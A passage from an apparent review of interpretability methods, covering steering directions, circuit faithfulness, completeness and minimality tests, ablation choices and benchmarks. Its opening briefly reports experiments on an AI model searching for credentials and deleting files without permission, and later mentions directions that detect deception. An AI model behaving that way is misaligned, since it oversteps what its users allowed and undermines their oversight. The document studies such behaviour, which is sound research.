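If an episode starts at the medium level, a push in either direction reduces the searching, as in the credentials episode. If it starts at the low level, a moderate upward push raises the rate from 40% to 72%, and a stronger one lowers it to 19%.

A test at one strength would have missed this. An experimenter who tried only a strong upward push would conclude that the feature prevents the search, and one who tried only a downward push would conclude that the feature causes it. Combining the two results into one number doesn't help. In an experiment on destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, Anthropic reported the rate under positive steering minus the rate under negative steering. For the risky-code feature, this difference could be close to zero even though each push had a large effect.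 Measuring the behaviour at several strengths in both directions, and with no push, avoids the problem.

The two-role explanation is still a hypothesis. As support, Anthropic notes that the ten emotion directions most similar to the feature were all negative and intense, such as "disgusted" and "enraged". But the similarity was only 0.13 for the closest three, on a scale where 1 means identical, and the detailed results come from one transcript.

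### Reading a concept and changing it

Many researchers choose a steering direction because it detects the concept well. Sadeghi and Becker showed that the best direction for detecting a concept is usually not the best one for changing it. A simple case shows why. Suppose a model stores a concept s in the first of two numbers, together with an unrelated quantity n, and stores n alone in the second:

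h = (s + n, n)

The best probe for s subtracts the second number from the first, so it points along (1, −1). But the concept changes only the first number, so the mean difference points along (1, 0). A push of length 1 along the mean difference raises the first number by 1. A push of that length along the probe direction raises it by only 0.71 and lowers the second number by 0.71, which disturbs n.

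The choice of direction also affects necessity tests. Projecting out the probe direction leaves (s/2 + n, s/2 + n), which still contains some of the concept, while projecting out the mean difference leaves (0, n), which contains none. An experimenter who removed only the probe direction might find the behaviour intact and wrongly conclude that the model does not need the concept.

Sadeghi and Becker tested a series of directions ranging from a probe direction to the mean difference, in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared the directions at strengths that had the same side effect on neutral text. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the direction that steered best was closer to the mean difference than the direction that read the concept best. For truthfulness, the best probe direction shifted the models' preference for true answers only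 21–64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the mean difference.

The best layer for probing can also differ from the best layer for steering. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, studied emotions in three models that process text, sound and images. They trained probes at every layer, then steered at one layer at a time and used a separate classifier to score the emotion in the generated text.

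| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for reading | Best layer for steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 |

In the Qwen model, steering toward joy at layer 27 raised the classifier's joy score by 0.02, the same as steering in a random direction. The paper's headline figure is that steering four better layers together was about 26 times as effective as steering layer 27 alone. Steering only layer 18 raised the score by 0.15, about seven times the effect at layer 27, but the confidence interval for that increase just included zero.

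Wang, Dang and colleagues suggest that by layer 27, the Qwen model's next word is already set, because words for the target emotion typically enter its top 50 candidates at layer 23. If so, a late layer can be both easy to read and hard to steer because the next word is already set. This can't explain MiniCPM, where the best layer for reading comes before the best layer for steering. Steering MiniCPM toward joy at four layers together also had no clear effect, so its best steering layer is uncertain.

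A readable direction sometimes hardly steers the model, as researchers have also found for some directions that detect deception. Walsh and Barkett tested whether Gemma distinguishes paper gains and losses from realized ones, since people take different risks in the two situations. A direction at layer 18 separated the two kinds of prompt, including prompts not used to find it. They then steered along it while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change was zero at every strength. The average wager rose by about 7 francs at a strength of +50 and by about 12 at −50, whereas a direction that controlled risk-taking should have opposite effects when its sign changes.

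When Walsh and Barkett instead asked the model which kind of outcome a prompt described, steering shifted its answers slightly, as expected. The share of "realized" answers rose from 14% to 20% at +100 and fell to 12% at −100. The direction therefore has some effect on the output, but little or none on the wagers.

This is a failed sufficiency test for one direction at one layer, and a different layer might have worked better. The result also doesn't show whether this distinction is necessary for the model's wagers. An experimenter could test that by projecting the direction out and checking whether the wagers on the two kinds of prompt still differ.

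## Testing a whole circuit: faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A claim that a set of components forms the circuit for a task implies that they perform the task together, that nothing outside the circuit contributes, and that everything inside it does. Tests on single heads or directions can't establish this, because the effect of removing several components together rarely equals the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed judging the whole circuit by its faithfulness, completeness and minimality.

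### The three criteria

Let M be the full model and C a circuit. To run the circuit alone, researchers give the model a clean input and ablate every component outside C. F(C) is the average performance in that run, here the mean logit difference on the name task. C \ K is the circuit without the components in a set K, M \ K is the full model without them, and K ∪ {v} is K together with one more component v. The criteria are:

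- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every subset K of C.
- **Minimality:** for every component v in C, there is some set K of other components in C for which |F(C \ K) − F(C \ (K ∪ {v}))| is large.

Faithfulness is a sufficiency test with the rest of the network ablated. It is one of four ways to test a circuit by patching that Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, distinguish:

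| Input | What the experimenter patches | Expected result for a good circuit | Tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| clean | corrupted activations into the circuit | the behaviour fails | necessity |
| clean | corrupted activations into everything else | the behaviour survives | sufficiency |
| corrupted | clean activations into the circuit | the behaviour appears | sufficiency |
| corrupted | clean activations into everything else | the behaviour stays absent | necessity |

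Corrupting everything outside the circuit is a stricter sufficiency test than copying in a name mover's clean output. The clean output carries the effects of earlier heads, including heads outside the circuit. When everything outside the circuit is corrupted, the name mover has to recompute its output from what the rest of the circuit supplies. Wang and colleagues' faithfulness test is of this stricter kind, although it replaces activations outside the circuit with averages instead of corrupted values.

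Completeness requires that, for every subset K of the circuit C, the circuit and the full model perform similarly when K is ablated from both. When K is empty, this is the faithfulness test. When K is the whole circuit, F(C \ K) is the performance with everything ablated, so the model without the circuit should do no better than that. This is the necessity test that researchers usually run, "removing the circuit breaks the task", but it covers only one choice of K, and a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets.

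Minimality is a necessity test that allows other components to be removed before the one being tested. A backup head that matters only after the name movers are removed therefore passes. To show that a component belongs in the circuit, it is enough to find one set K whose prior removal makes the component matter. Completeness must hold for every K, so a single failure refutes it, and testing only a sample of subsets cannot prove it.

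### A model with two redundant paths

Wang and colleagues explain the need for completeness with a hypothetical model that has five heads and two separate paths to the same answer. Head b depends on the output of head a, and head d depends on the output of head c. Either pair can produce the right answer, which scores 1, and otherwise the score is 0. Head e does nothing.

| Circuit | F(C) | F(M \ C) | Faithful | Removing it breaks the task | Complete | Minimal |
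| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a, b | 1 | 1 | yes | no | no | yes |
| a, c | 0 | 0 | no | yes | no | no |
| a, b, c | 1 | 0 | yes | yes | no | no |
| a, b, c, d | 1 | 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| a, b, c, d, e | 1 | 0 | yes | yes | yes | no |

The circuit {a, b} reproduces the model perfectly, so checking only faithfulness would not reveal that it is incomplete. Removing K = {a} from both the circuit and the model reduces the circuit's score to 0, but the model still scores 1 because c and d are intact.

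In the complete circuit {a, b, c, d}, removing a alone does not change the score. But a still passes the minimality test, because removing it after c has been removed lowers the score from 1 to 0. Removing e never changes the score, whichever set K is removed first, so a circuit that included e would not be minimal.

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, point out that a complete circuit must be both necessary and sufficient. But a circuit can be necessary and sufficient without being complete, as {*a*, *b*, *c*} shows. This circuit can do the task alone, and the model can't do the task without it, but ablating *a* disables the circuit and not the full model. Chang and Bergen still suggest that researchers may have to settle for necessity and sufficiency, because testing every subset is usually impractical.

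Some researchers now use "completeness" for the weaker removal test. Chen and colleagues judge completeness by how much the model's output changes when they remove the circuit. By that standard, {a, c} is complete, although it can't produce any right answers.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, avoid both terms and measure necessity and sufficiency directly. They studied how models learn to continue "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". Let G be the average log-probability of "is" minus that of "are", and let C be a candidate set of components. Then

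necessity = (G on "key" − G on "key" with C mean-ablated) / (G on "key")

sufficiency = (G on "key" − G on "key" with C's activations from "keys") / (G on "key" − G on "keys")

They preferred this sufficiency measure to faithfulness because it is hard to define the rest of the circuit, particularly when C is a single component. The drawback is that the rest of the model keeps running normally, so C may depend on parts that nobody has identified. At each stage of training, Yao and colleagues looked for the smallest set of top-ranked neurons that scored at least 50% on both measures. A set can meet this threshold even if removing it leaves half of the model's preference for the right verb.

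### How the indirect object circuit scored

Wang and colleagues tested their 26-head circuit for the name task in GPT-2 small by ablating the other heads. The logit difference stayed within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. The circuit includes each head only at particular positions in the sentence, and it uses only 1.1% of all pairs of head and position.

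This result depends on more than the 26 heads, because Wang and colleagues left every MLP block in place. When they knocked out every MLP block except the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the wrong name had a higher logit than the right one. The heads are therefore sufficient only in combination with the MLP blocks, whose role they left for later work.

To test completeness, they chose subsets K in three ways. Random subsets and whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers, gave small differences between the circuit and the model. They then built subsets one head at a time, choosing each head from ten random candidates to make the difference as large as possible. This search found differences of up to 3.09, so removing the same heads from both could make the circuit and the model differ by almost as much as the intact model's entire preference for the right name.

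One of these subsets contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The others were similarly mixed, and Wang and colleagues could not tell from them what the circuit was missing. The circuit therefore fails completeness, although it appeared complete when subsets were chosen in the other two ways.

For minimality, they looked for a set K for each head that would show its contribution:

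| Head | Type | Heads already removed (K) | Logit difference before removing the head | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L5H5 | induction | the other three induction heads | 2.12 | 0.97 |
| L7H9 | S-inhibition | the other three S-inhibition heads | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| L11H9 | backup name mover | all other name movers and backups, and the negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| L9H6 | name mover | the other two name movers | 1.91 | 2.11 |

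Wang and colleagues counted a head as passing if it changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the full model's value, and every head did. This standard is lenient, and L11H9 barely meets it even after most of the heads that do the same job are removed. The criterion also ignores the direction of the change. L9H6 passes because removing it improved the circuit's performance, which is odd for a head that supposedly supplies the answer.

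Wang and colleagues also tested a naive circuit of 13 heads, which included the name movers and the main heads that guide their attention, but no backups or negative name movers. Its performance was within 0.1 of the full model's, making it more faithful than the circuit with twice as many heads. One likely reason is that it lacked the negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10. In the larger circuit, removing L10H7 after L11H10 had already been removed raised the logit difference from 3.13 to 4.07. A circuit that leaves out both helpful and harmful heads can therefore match the model's average performance closely while omitting much of what the model does.

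The two circuits differed on completeness. When random subsets or whole classes of heads were removed, the model did much better than the naive circuit, as expected if the model had backups that the circuit lacked. The step-by-step search found similarly large failures in both circuits. The 26-head circuit therefore explains the redundancy in GPT-2 small better than the naive one does, but still only partially.

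Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating the right name too should cause errors. They tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the part where John gives something away. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary sentences. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors. This result supports the proposed algorithm more than it supports the choice of heads. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these passages without the circuit.

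### When removing every head does less damage

In knockouts by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, removing only the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference on the name task by 4.75, while removing all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68. Removing the circuit had the larger effect on 860 of 1,000 sentence pairs, so a few unusual sentences do not explain the result. The result is unexpected if the circuit produces most of the logit difference, because removing all the heads should then lower it at least as much as removing the circuit.

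The explanation is an interaction between the circuit and the other 118 heads. For any two groups of heads,

damage from removing both = damage from removing one + damage from removing the other + cross-interaction

Ablating only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44. If the two groups worked independently, ablating both would lower it by 4.75 + 1.44 = 6.19. It actually fell by 3.68, so the cross-interaction is −2.52 after allowing for rounding. Ablating the 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already ablated, which accounts for the 2.52.

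The circuit also fails the completeness test for two choices of K. The gap between circuit and model is 1.44 when K is empty and 1.08 when K is the whole circuit, and both would be close to zero if the circuit were complete. A researcher who divided the damage from removing the circuit by the damage from removing every head would conclude that the circuit accounts for 129% of the behaviour.

The same formula works for pairs of heads. In an AND gate, removing A, B or both lowers the output by 1, so the cross-interaction is −1. In an OR gate, removing either input alone has no effect, but removing both lowers the output by 1, so the cross-interaction is +1. (INT has the opposite signs because it measures what each part adds to a corrupted run instead of what a clean run loses.) Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired each of the four S-inhibition heads with each of the nine heads that detect repeated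 names. All 36 pairs had a negative cross-interaction, as expected if the S-inhibition heads depend on those earlier heads.

For larger groups, the formula needs a separate term for every combination of two or more heads. So measuring each of the 144 heads alone, however accurately, isn't enough to predict the effect of removing a circuit.

### How the choice of ablation changes the score

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured a faithfulness gap of 1.44, about three times the 0.46 that Wang and colleagues reported for the same heads. Wang and colleagues ablated with average activations and included each head in the circuit only at its assigned positions, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues used activations from one matched sentence and included each head at all positions.

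Miller and colleagues had already found in 2024 that such choices can change the result completely. One choice is whether to ablate components, such as attention heads, or the connections between them (edges). Ablating a head changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes the input to only one later component. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges but tested it by ablating whole heads.

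When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the circuit's score rose substantially. Replacing activations with those from individual three-name sentences gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, and ablating at every position gave lower scores than respecting the positions specified in the circuit. Some combinations of these choices scored above 100% and others below 0%. The combination that best matched Wang and colleagues' description, with edges and specific positions, had a median score well above 100%.

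A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether logit differences are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the model's logit difference is 1 on one prompt and 5 on another, and the circuit's is 2 and 3 on the same prompts. Averaging first gives 2.5 for the circuit and 3 for the model, or 83%. Dividing first gives 200% and 60%, which average to 130%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they divided first.

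The scores also varied widely between prompts under a single method, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model on average but differed from it on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases along with the average, because overshoots on some prompts can cancel out undershoots on others.

They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. With zero ablation, a circuit has to include the components that make the model predict a name, whereas with mean ablation over similar sentences, it only has to choose between the names. Neither method is the correct one, but a score of 87% means little unless the ablation method is reported with it.

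Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, encountered the same problem with a much larger circuit. They studied how models learn arbitrary labels from examples in a prompt. For instance, the model sees several sentences labelled "foo" or "bar" by topic and has to label a new one. In Qwen3-4B, they identified heads that store each example's category at its label, heads that look up the matching labels, and heads that counteract a bias toward the most recent label. They scored the model by its margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one.

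Gao and Gao first tested the circuit by keeping its 67 heads and replacing the outputs of all the others with averages over natural text. The intact model's margin was +1.13 when the labels were rare words and +0.55 when they were symbols such as "foo". With only the circuit, the margins fell to −0.79 and −0.88, respectively. Keeping 67 random heads gave similar margins (−0.83 and −0.79), as did keeping no heads (−0.82 and −0.81), so the test could not distinguish the circuit from random heads or from no heads at all. They explain that replacing the outputs of about a thousand heads with averages from unrelated text gave the later layers inputs unlike any they normally receive.

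They then took the replacement activations from similar prompts with the same pair of labels, and expanded the circuit to 79 heads:

| Heads kept | Margin, rare-word labels | Margin, symbol labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| all heads | +1.14 | +0.55 |
| 79-head circuit | +0.67 | +0.27 |
| random set of about the same size | +0.16 | −0.10 |
| none | +0.19 | −0.14 |

The circuit now keeps roughly half the margin or more, while random heads keep almost none. But a small mistake in choosing the replacement can still distort the results. An early version mixed prompts with different pairs of labels, which moved some results by up to a full unit, as much as the effect itself.

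Gao and Gao later added 110 heads that matter when the labels are meaningful words. On the original prompts, the resulting 189-head circuit exceeded the intact model's margin by 1.26 with rare words and 0.89 with symbols. They take this as evidence that the circuit is complete in the layers where the mechanism operates, since removing the other late heads no longer does any harm. But under Wang and colleagues' formula, a gap in either direction reduces faithfulness, so the larger circuit is less faithful than the 79-head one, whose gaps were 0.47 and 0.28. The heads left out of the larger circuit hold the margin down, so an explanation of the intact model's margin has to include them.

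The test also covers only part of the computation, because Gao and Gao replaced heads only at the position where the model gives its answer and left everything at earlier positions intact. The test therefore shows that the circuit is largely sufficient for reading labels that the full model has already stored. They used separate patching experiments to study how the model stores the labels.

In Gao and Gao's minimality test on Qwen3-4B, removing any single head lowered the score by at most 0.14. They did not run Wang and colleagues' version, which removes other heads first, so their results don't show how many heads are dispensable and how many only seem so because other heads can substitute for them.

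### Comparing a circuit with random ones

The random sets in Gao and Gao's experiment revealed that their first test was uninformative. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned comparisons of this kind into statistical tests. They began with three strict tests of circuits made of edges:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit should outscore the full model on about half of the prompts. They allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
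- **Independence:** once they knock out the circuit, the remaining network's scores should be statistically unrelated to the intact model's scores.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge should change the circuit's score more than removing a useless edge would. To estimate the effect of a useless edge, they added random paths to the circuit and then removed an edge from them.

They applied the tests to four circuits that other researchers had found in trained transformers:

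| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| indirect object (GPT-2 small) | fail | fail | fail |
| later year, as in "from 1732 to 17" (GPT-2 small) | fail | fail | fail |
| variable names in Python documentation (small transformer) | fail | fail | pass |
| continuing a repeated sequence (small transformer) | fail | pass | pass |

Circuits in two networks compiled from known programs passed all three tests, so it is possible to pass them. But a pass means only that the data did not contradict the ideal, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real violation. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences. A circuit that scores far too high on half of the prompts and far too low on the other half would pass, while one that scores slightly too low on every prompt would fail.

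The indirect object circuit passed Wang and colleagues' minimality test but failed this one because this test removes an edge from the otherwise intact circuit, which corresponds to an empty K. This makes a redundant edge look unnecessary. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the circuit's edges, and about 50% of the edges in the later-year circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. Some of those edges may be useless, and others may be backups that would matter after further removals.

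Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with random circuits, which they built by adding random paths from the input to the output. The two GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. A random circuit of that size usually lacks some of the edges that matter. The comparison is strong evidence that the two circuits are special, even though they fail the strict tests.

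Their necessity results were harder to interpret. Knocking out any of the four circuits did more damage than knocking out a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. But for both GPT-2 circuits, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out the circuit, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues later found with heads. Shi and colleagues saw this when they took replacement activations from matched prompts, but not when they used zero ablation. They concluded that the damage from a knockout is not enough to judge a circuit.

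Sufficiency tests also need a control, especially when an optimiser has searched for the circuit. Chang and Bergen looked for a small part of a language model that makes bigram predictions, which predict the next token from the current token alone. They used gradient descent to decide which weights to keep and set the others to zero. In the billion-parameter model Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings (the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back) were enough for a correlation of 0.959 with true bigram predictions.

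Chang and Bergen then repeated the search in a version of Pythia 1B with random weights, keeping only the trained embeddings. With no limit on size, the search found a subnetwork with a correlation of 0.986, compared with 0.987 in the trained model. Success at the task alone therefore doesn't show that training put a bigram mechanism into the layers. Their better evidence is that removing the subnetwork from the trained model severely damages the model's predictions. However, the tests show that the subnetwork is sufficient for bigram predictions and necessary for next-token predictions in general, which is weaker than being necessary and sufficient for the same behaviour.

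Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, ran both tests on one behaviour, with random controls for each. They used pairs of unfinished sentences such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which does not. In each of four models, they ranked the edges by estimated importance and found the smallest top-ranked set that restored 85% of the difference between the two sentences. This set contained 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and 7–13% in the other models. Random sets of the same size restored almost nothing.

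Destroying the behaviour took far fewer edges. Removing only the top 20 left less than 10% of the difference, while removing other groups of 20 did much less damage. If the behaviour depends on a chain of steps, removing one step is enough to stop it, but restoring it requires all of them. A short list of necessary edges can therefore leave out most of the mechanism. Punzo and colleagues also removed the whole circuit, repeated the search on what remained, and found no strong backup circuit. This directly checks for the second path that a faithful circuit might omit, though it doesn't test every subset K.

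### Recovering redundant connections

Most automatic methods look for the smallest circuit that is still faithful. When a model has redundant paths, this goal works against completeness, because a second path adds edges without improving faithfulness. Chen and colleagues found that the smallest faithful circuit needs every input to each AND gate but only one input to each OR gate, while the smallest circuit whose removal breaks the task needs only one input to each AND gate but every input to each OR gate. Both circuits need every input to each ADDER gate.

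What a method misses depends on how it searches. Suppose edges A and B feed an OR gate, and a method tests edges by noising. If it removes A first, the output doesn't change, so it discards A. Removing B then destroys the output, so it keeps B. If it had started with B, it would have kept A instead, so two runs can return different circuits that are equally faithful. A method that scores every edge separately in the intact model does worse. It discards both edges because neither appears to matter. Denoising has the corresponding problem with AND gates.

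Chen and colleagues proposed searching in both directions at once. Instead of minimising only the difference between the circuit and the model when they noise the edges outside the circuit, they minimise the sum of that difference and the corresponding difference under denoising:

total error = error when noising everything outside the circuit + error when denoising everything outside the circuit

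This objective favors keeping an edge that matters in either direction. They added it to three existing search methods and tested them on GPT-2 small with the name task, the later-year task and a grammar task. They compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 edges.

Removing the combined circuits damaged the model more than removing circuits found by noising alone. The increase in damage was greatest for the method that scores edges separately, as expected from the argument about OR gates. The combined circuits also varied less between runs. Chen and colleagues ran each search 30 times with different random seeds and counted the edges that differed between pairs of circuits. For 1,000-edge circuits on the name task, the combined search reduced the average difference by about 5, 22 and 90 edges in the three methods.

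Faithfulness stayed about the same, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that their circuits are better than existing ones. But their theory predicts an unchanged score, because the additional OR inputs are redundant as long as the others work.

Their evidence for completeness comes from removing whole circuits, so it does not rule out the failures that Wang and colleagues found by removing selected subsets. The method can also miss a backup that stays dormant until another component fails. It recovers OR gates whose inputs are active on the clean prompt, so denoising one input has an effect. A dormant backup has no useful activation on that prompt, so denoising it restores nothing useful and noising it removes nothing. To find such a backup, researchers still have to remove the components it backs up and search again.

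## Tests on systems whose mechanism is known

Nobody knows the true circuit for the name task in GPT-2 small, so researchers can't check a proposed circuit against it. But they can check the tests by running them on systems that people designed and fully understand.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. They used a simulation of its 3,510 transistors that was accurate enough to run the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each game.

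Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. In some cases only Donkey Kong stopped, so an experimenter might call the transistor removed "the Donkey Kong transistor".

The transistor is necessary for Donkey Kong, since without it Donkey Kong fails and the other two games still start. But Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading". The transistor only performs a small part of some simple operation, such as adding two numbers. Suppose Donkey Kong is the only one of the three whose startup code has to carry a digit at a certain place in a sum. Removing the transistor that handles this carry would then stop only Donkey Kong. A fourth game that needed the same carry would fail too, and the label would no longer fit. Switching the transistor on also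 wouldn't make the chip play Donkey Kong.

The transistor would pass the kind of specificity check that Li and Subramani ran on circuits, because removing it harms one game and spares the others. But three games are too few to reveal what the transistor does. Jonas and Kording suggest making the processor repeat a single operation, such as one sum, so that a failure can be linked to that operation rather than to a game that uses it.

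They also found transistors whose switching rate closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although the five they show have no direct role in setting it. A probe on a neural network can mislead in the same way.

### Networks built from a known program

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One of the paper's programs calculates, at each position in a text, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the text "x a c x", the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

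The compiler turns steps that treat each position separately into MLP blocks, and steps that combine positions into attention heads. In this network, an MLP block writes 1 where the token is "x" and 0 elsewhere, and an attention head then averages these numbers over the positions so far. The residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds the 1s and 0s, and one holds their average. The network also has an attention layer and an MLP block that do nothing, so a test that finds either of them important is wrong.

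Compiled networks are much sparser than trained ones, with most weights and activations at zero, and they keep each variable in its own part of the residual stream. They also lack LayerNorm, which accounts for part of the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda measured.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained 86 more realistic networks to implement known circuits. Of these, 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified circuit for the name task. Gupta and colleagues first assigned each part of the program to a head or MLP block in a new network, then trained the network to give the right answers and respond correctly to patching. Patching an assigned component has to change the output exactly as changing the matching variable would change the program's output, while patching any other component has to leave the output unchanged. An earlier training method lacked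 the requirement for unassigned components, and in the networks it produced, components outside the intended circuit still affected the output.

Even in these networks, the intended circuit may not be the whole mechanism. Setting components outside it to zero can change the output, although replacing them with their averages does not. Training only prevents these components from carrying information that varies between inputs, so they can still supply a constant that the circuit relies on. Training also patches these components one at a time, so it could miss a pair in which each compensates when the other is patched.

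To score a circuit-finding method, researchers use it to rank all the edges in a network by importance. They then calculate the probability that a random edge from the true circuit ranks above a random edge from outside it. This score, called the AUROC, is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one.

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 of the networks. ACDC, which patches one edge at a time and discards it if the output barely changes, did best. EAP-IG, the gradient-based method that Li and Subramani also used, did about as well. Subnetwork probing, which learns by gradient descent which components to keep, did clearly worse than ACDC, although the two were about equal in an earlier comparison against circuits that people had found by hand. Part of the difference may be due to the networks' unusually small gradients, which put some gradient-based methods at a disadvantage.

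Compiled networks also rarely contain the interactions that complicate patching in trained models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured this interaction, which is the difference between the noising and denoising effects, in the 129 compiled programs in InterpBench's repository. In 99 programs, it was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output.

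The interaction is so rare because each operation in a Tracr network reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can arise only if a later operation combines the patched variable with something else that differs between the two inputs, for example by comparing two counts. Noising and denoising would give the same result in the 99 programs, unlike in GPT-2 small, so a method that succeeds on compiled networks may fail on trained ones. The measurement covers only the compiled networks, not the ones that Gupta and colleagues trained.

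### A benchmark on trained models

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which mostly uses trained language models. Its tasks are the name task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. One track, circuit localization, compares methods for finding the edges or components that matter for a task. The other, causal variable localization, compares methods for finding where a model stores a particular quantity, such as the digit carried in a sum.

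Because nobody knows the true circuits in these models, the first track scores them by faithfulness:

f = (score of the circuit − score with everything ablated) / (score of the model − score with everything ablated)

The score is a logit difference, so f is 1 when the circuit matches the model on average. Mueller and colleagues use each method to find circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and plot f against size. They then calculate two areas:

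- **Circuit performance ratio (CPR):** the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- **Circuit-model distance (CMD):** the area between the curve and the line f = 1. Zero is best.

Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.2 at almost every size, and another's have 0.9. The first method has a CPR of about 1.2 and a CMD of about 0.2, while the second has a CPR of about 0.9 and a CMD of about 0.1. The first method's higher CPR means it is better at finding components that help with the task, while the second's lower CMD means it is better at reproducing the model, including components that hurt performance on the task, such as the negative name movers. Researchers had used "faithfulness" for both goals.

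The benchmark also includes one network trained to implement a known circuit for the name task. The table compares AUROC scores for this network with CMD scores for two ordinary models on the same task.

| Method | Known circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen2.5 0.5B, CMD (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
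| EAP (gradient estimate) | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG (improved gradient estimate, best version here) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

EAP and EAP-IG estimate the effect of patching an edge, while exact patching measures it. Exact patching found the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small, but it was the worst method at recovering the one circuit the researchers knew, and ranked that circuit's edges worse than random scores did. Mueller and colleagues suggest this could be because they ran the slow method on fewer examples, or because the effects of single edges poorly predict the effect of removing several together. The AUROC for this ranking is probably noisy, since random scores averaged 0.44 instead of 0.5. Across all the tasks, EAP-IG did best overall.

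The second track tests whether a model uses the variables of a proposed algorithm. For a multiple-choice question, the algorithm might first find the position of the correct option and then look up its letter. To test this, researchers copy the supposed position signal from a prompt where the third option is correct into a second prompt where the first is correct. The model should then give the letter of the third option in the second prompt.

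When the researchers used distributed alignment search to find the position signal, Gemma 2 2B responded as predicted on the colour questions 77% of the time, averaged over layers. Choosing individual numbers in the activation gave 63%, and choosing SAE features gave 51%. Distributed alignment search has an advantage because it is the only one of these methods that learns its directions from the proposed algorithm. A high score doesn't prove that the model normally uses the direction, for the reasons Makelov and colleagues gave. For the digit carried in addition, the best result at any layer was 69%, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not have such a variable.

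### Several circuits that pass the same tests

Using a benchmark with a known circuit means assuming that each network has only one correct circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) questioned this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to examine exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that always computed XOR correctly.

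To explain a circuit, a researcher also has to say what each neuron computes. Méloux and colleagues tried to describe the neurons as logic gates and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit. For example, suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on, and 2 when both are on. The neuron computes OR if "on" means an output above 0.5, and AND if it means an output above 1.5, and both descriptions fit every activation.

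They also did the reverse, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that could implement it. They tried only two algorithms but found 159 ways to place them in the network that passed a patching test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, at least up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

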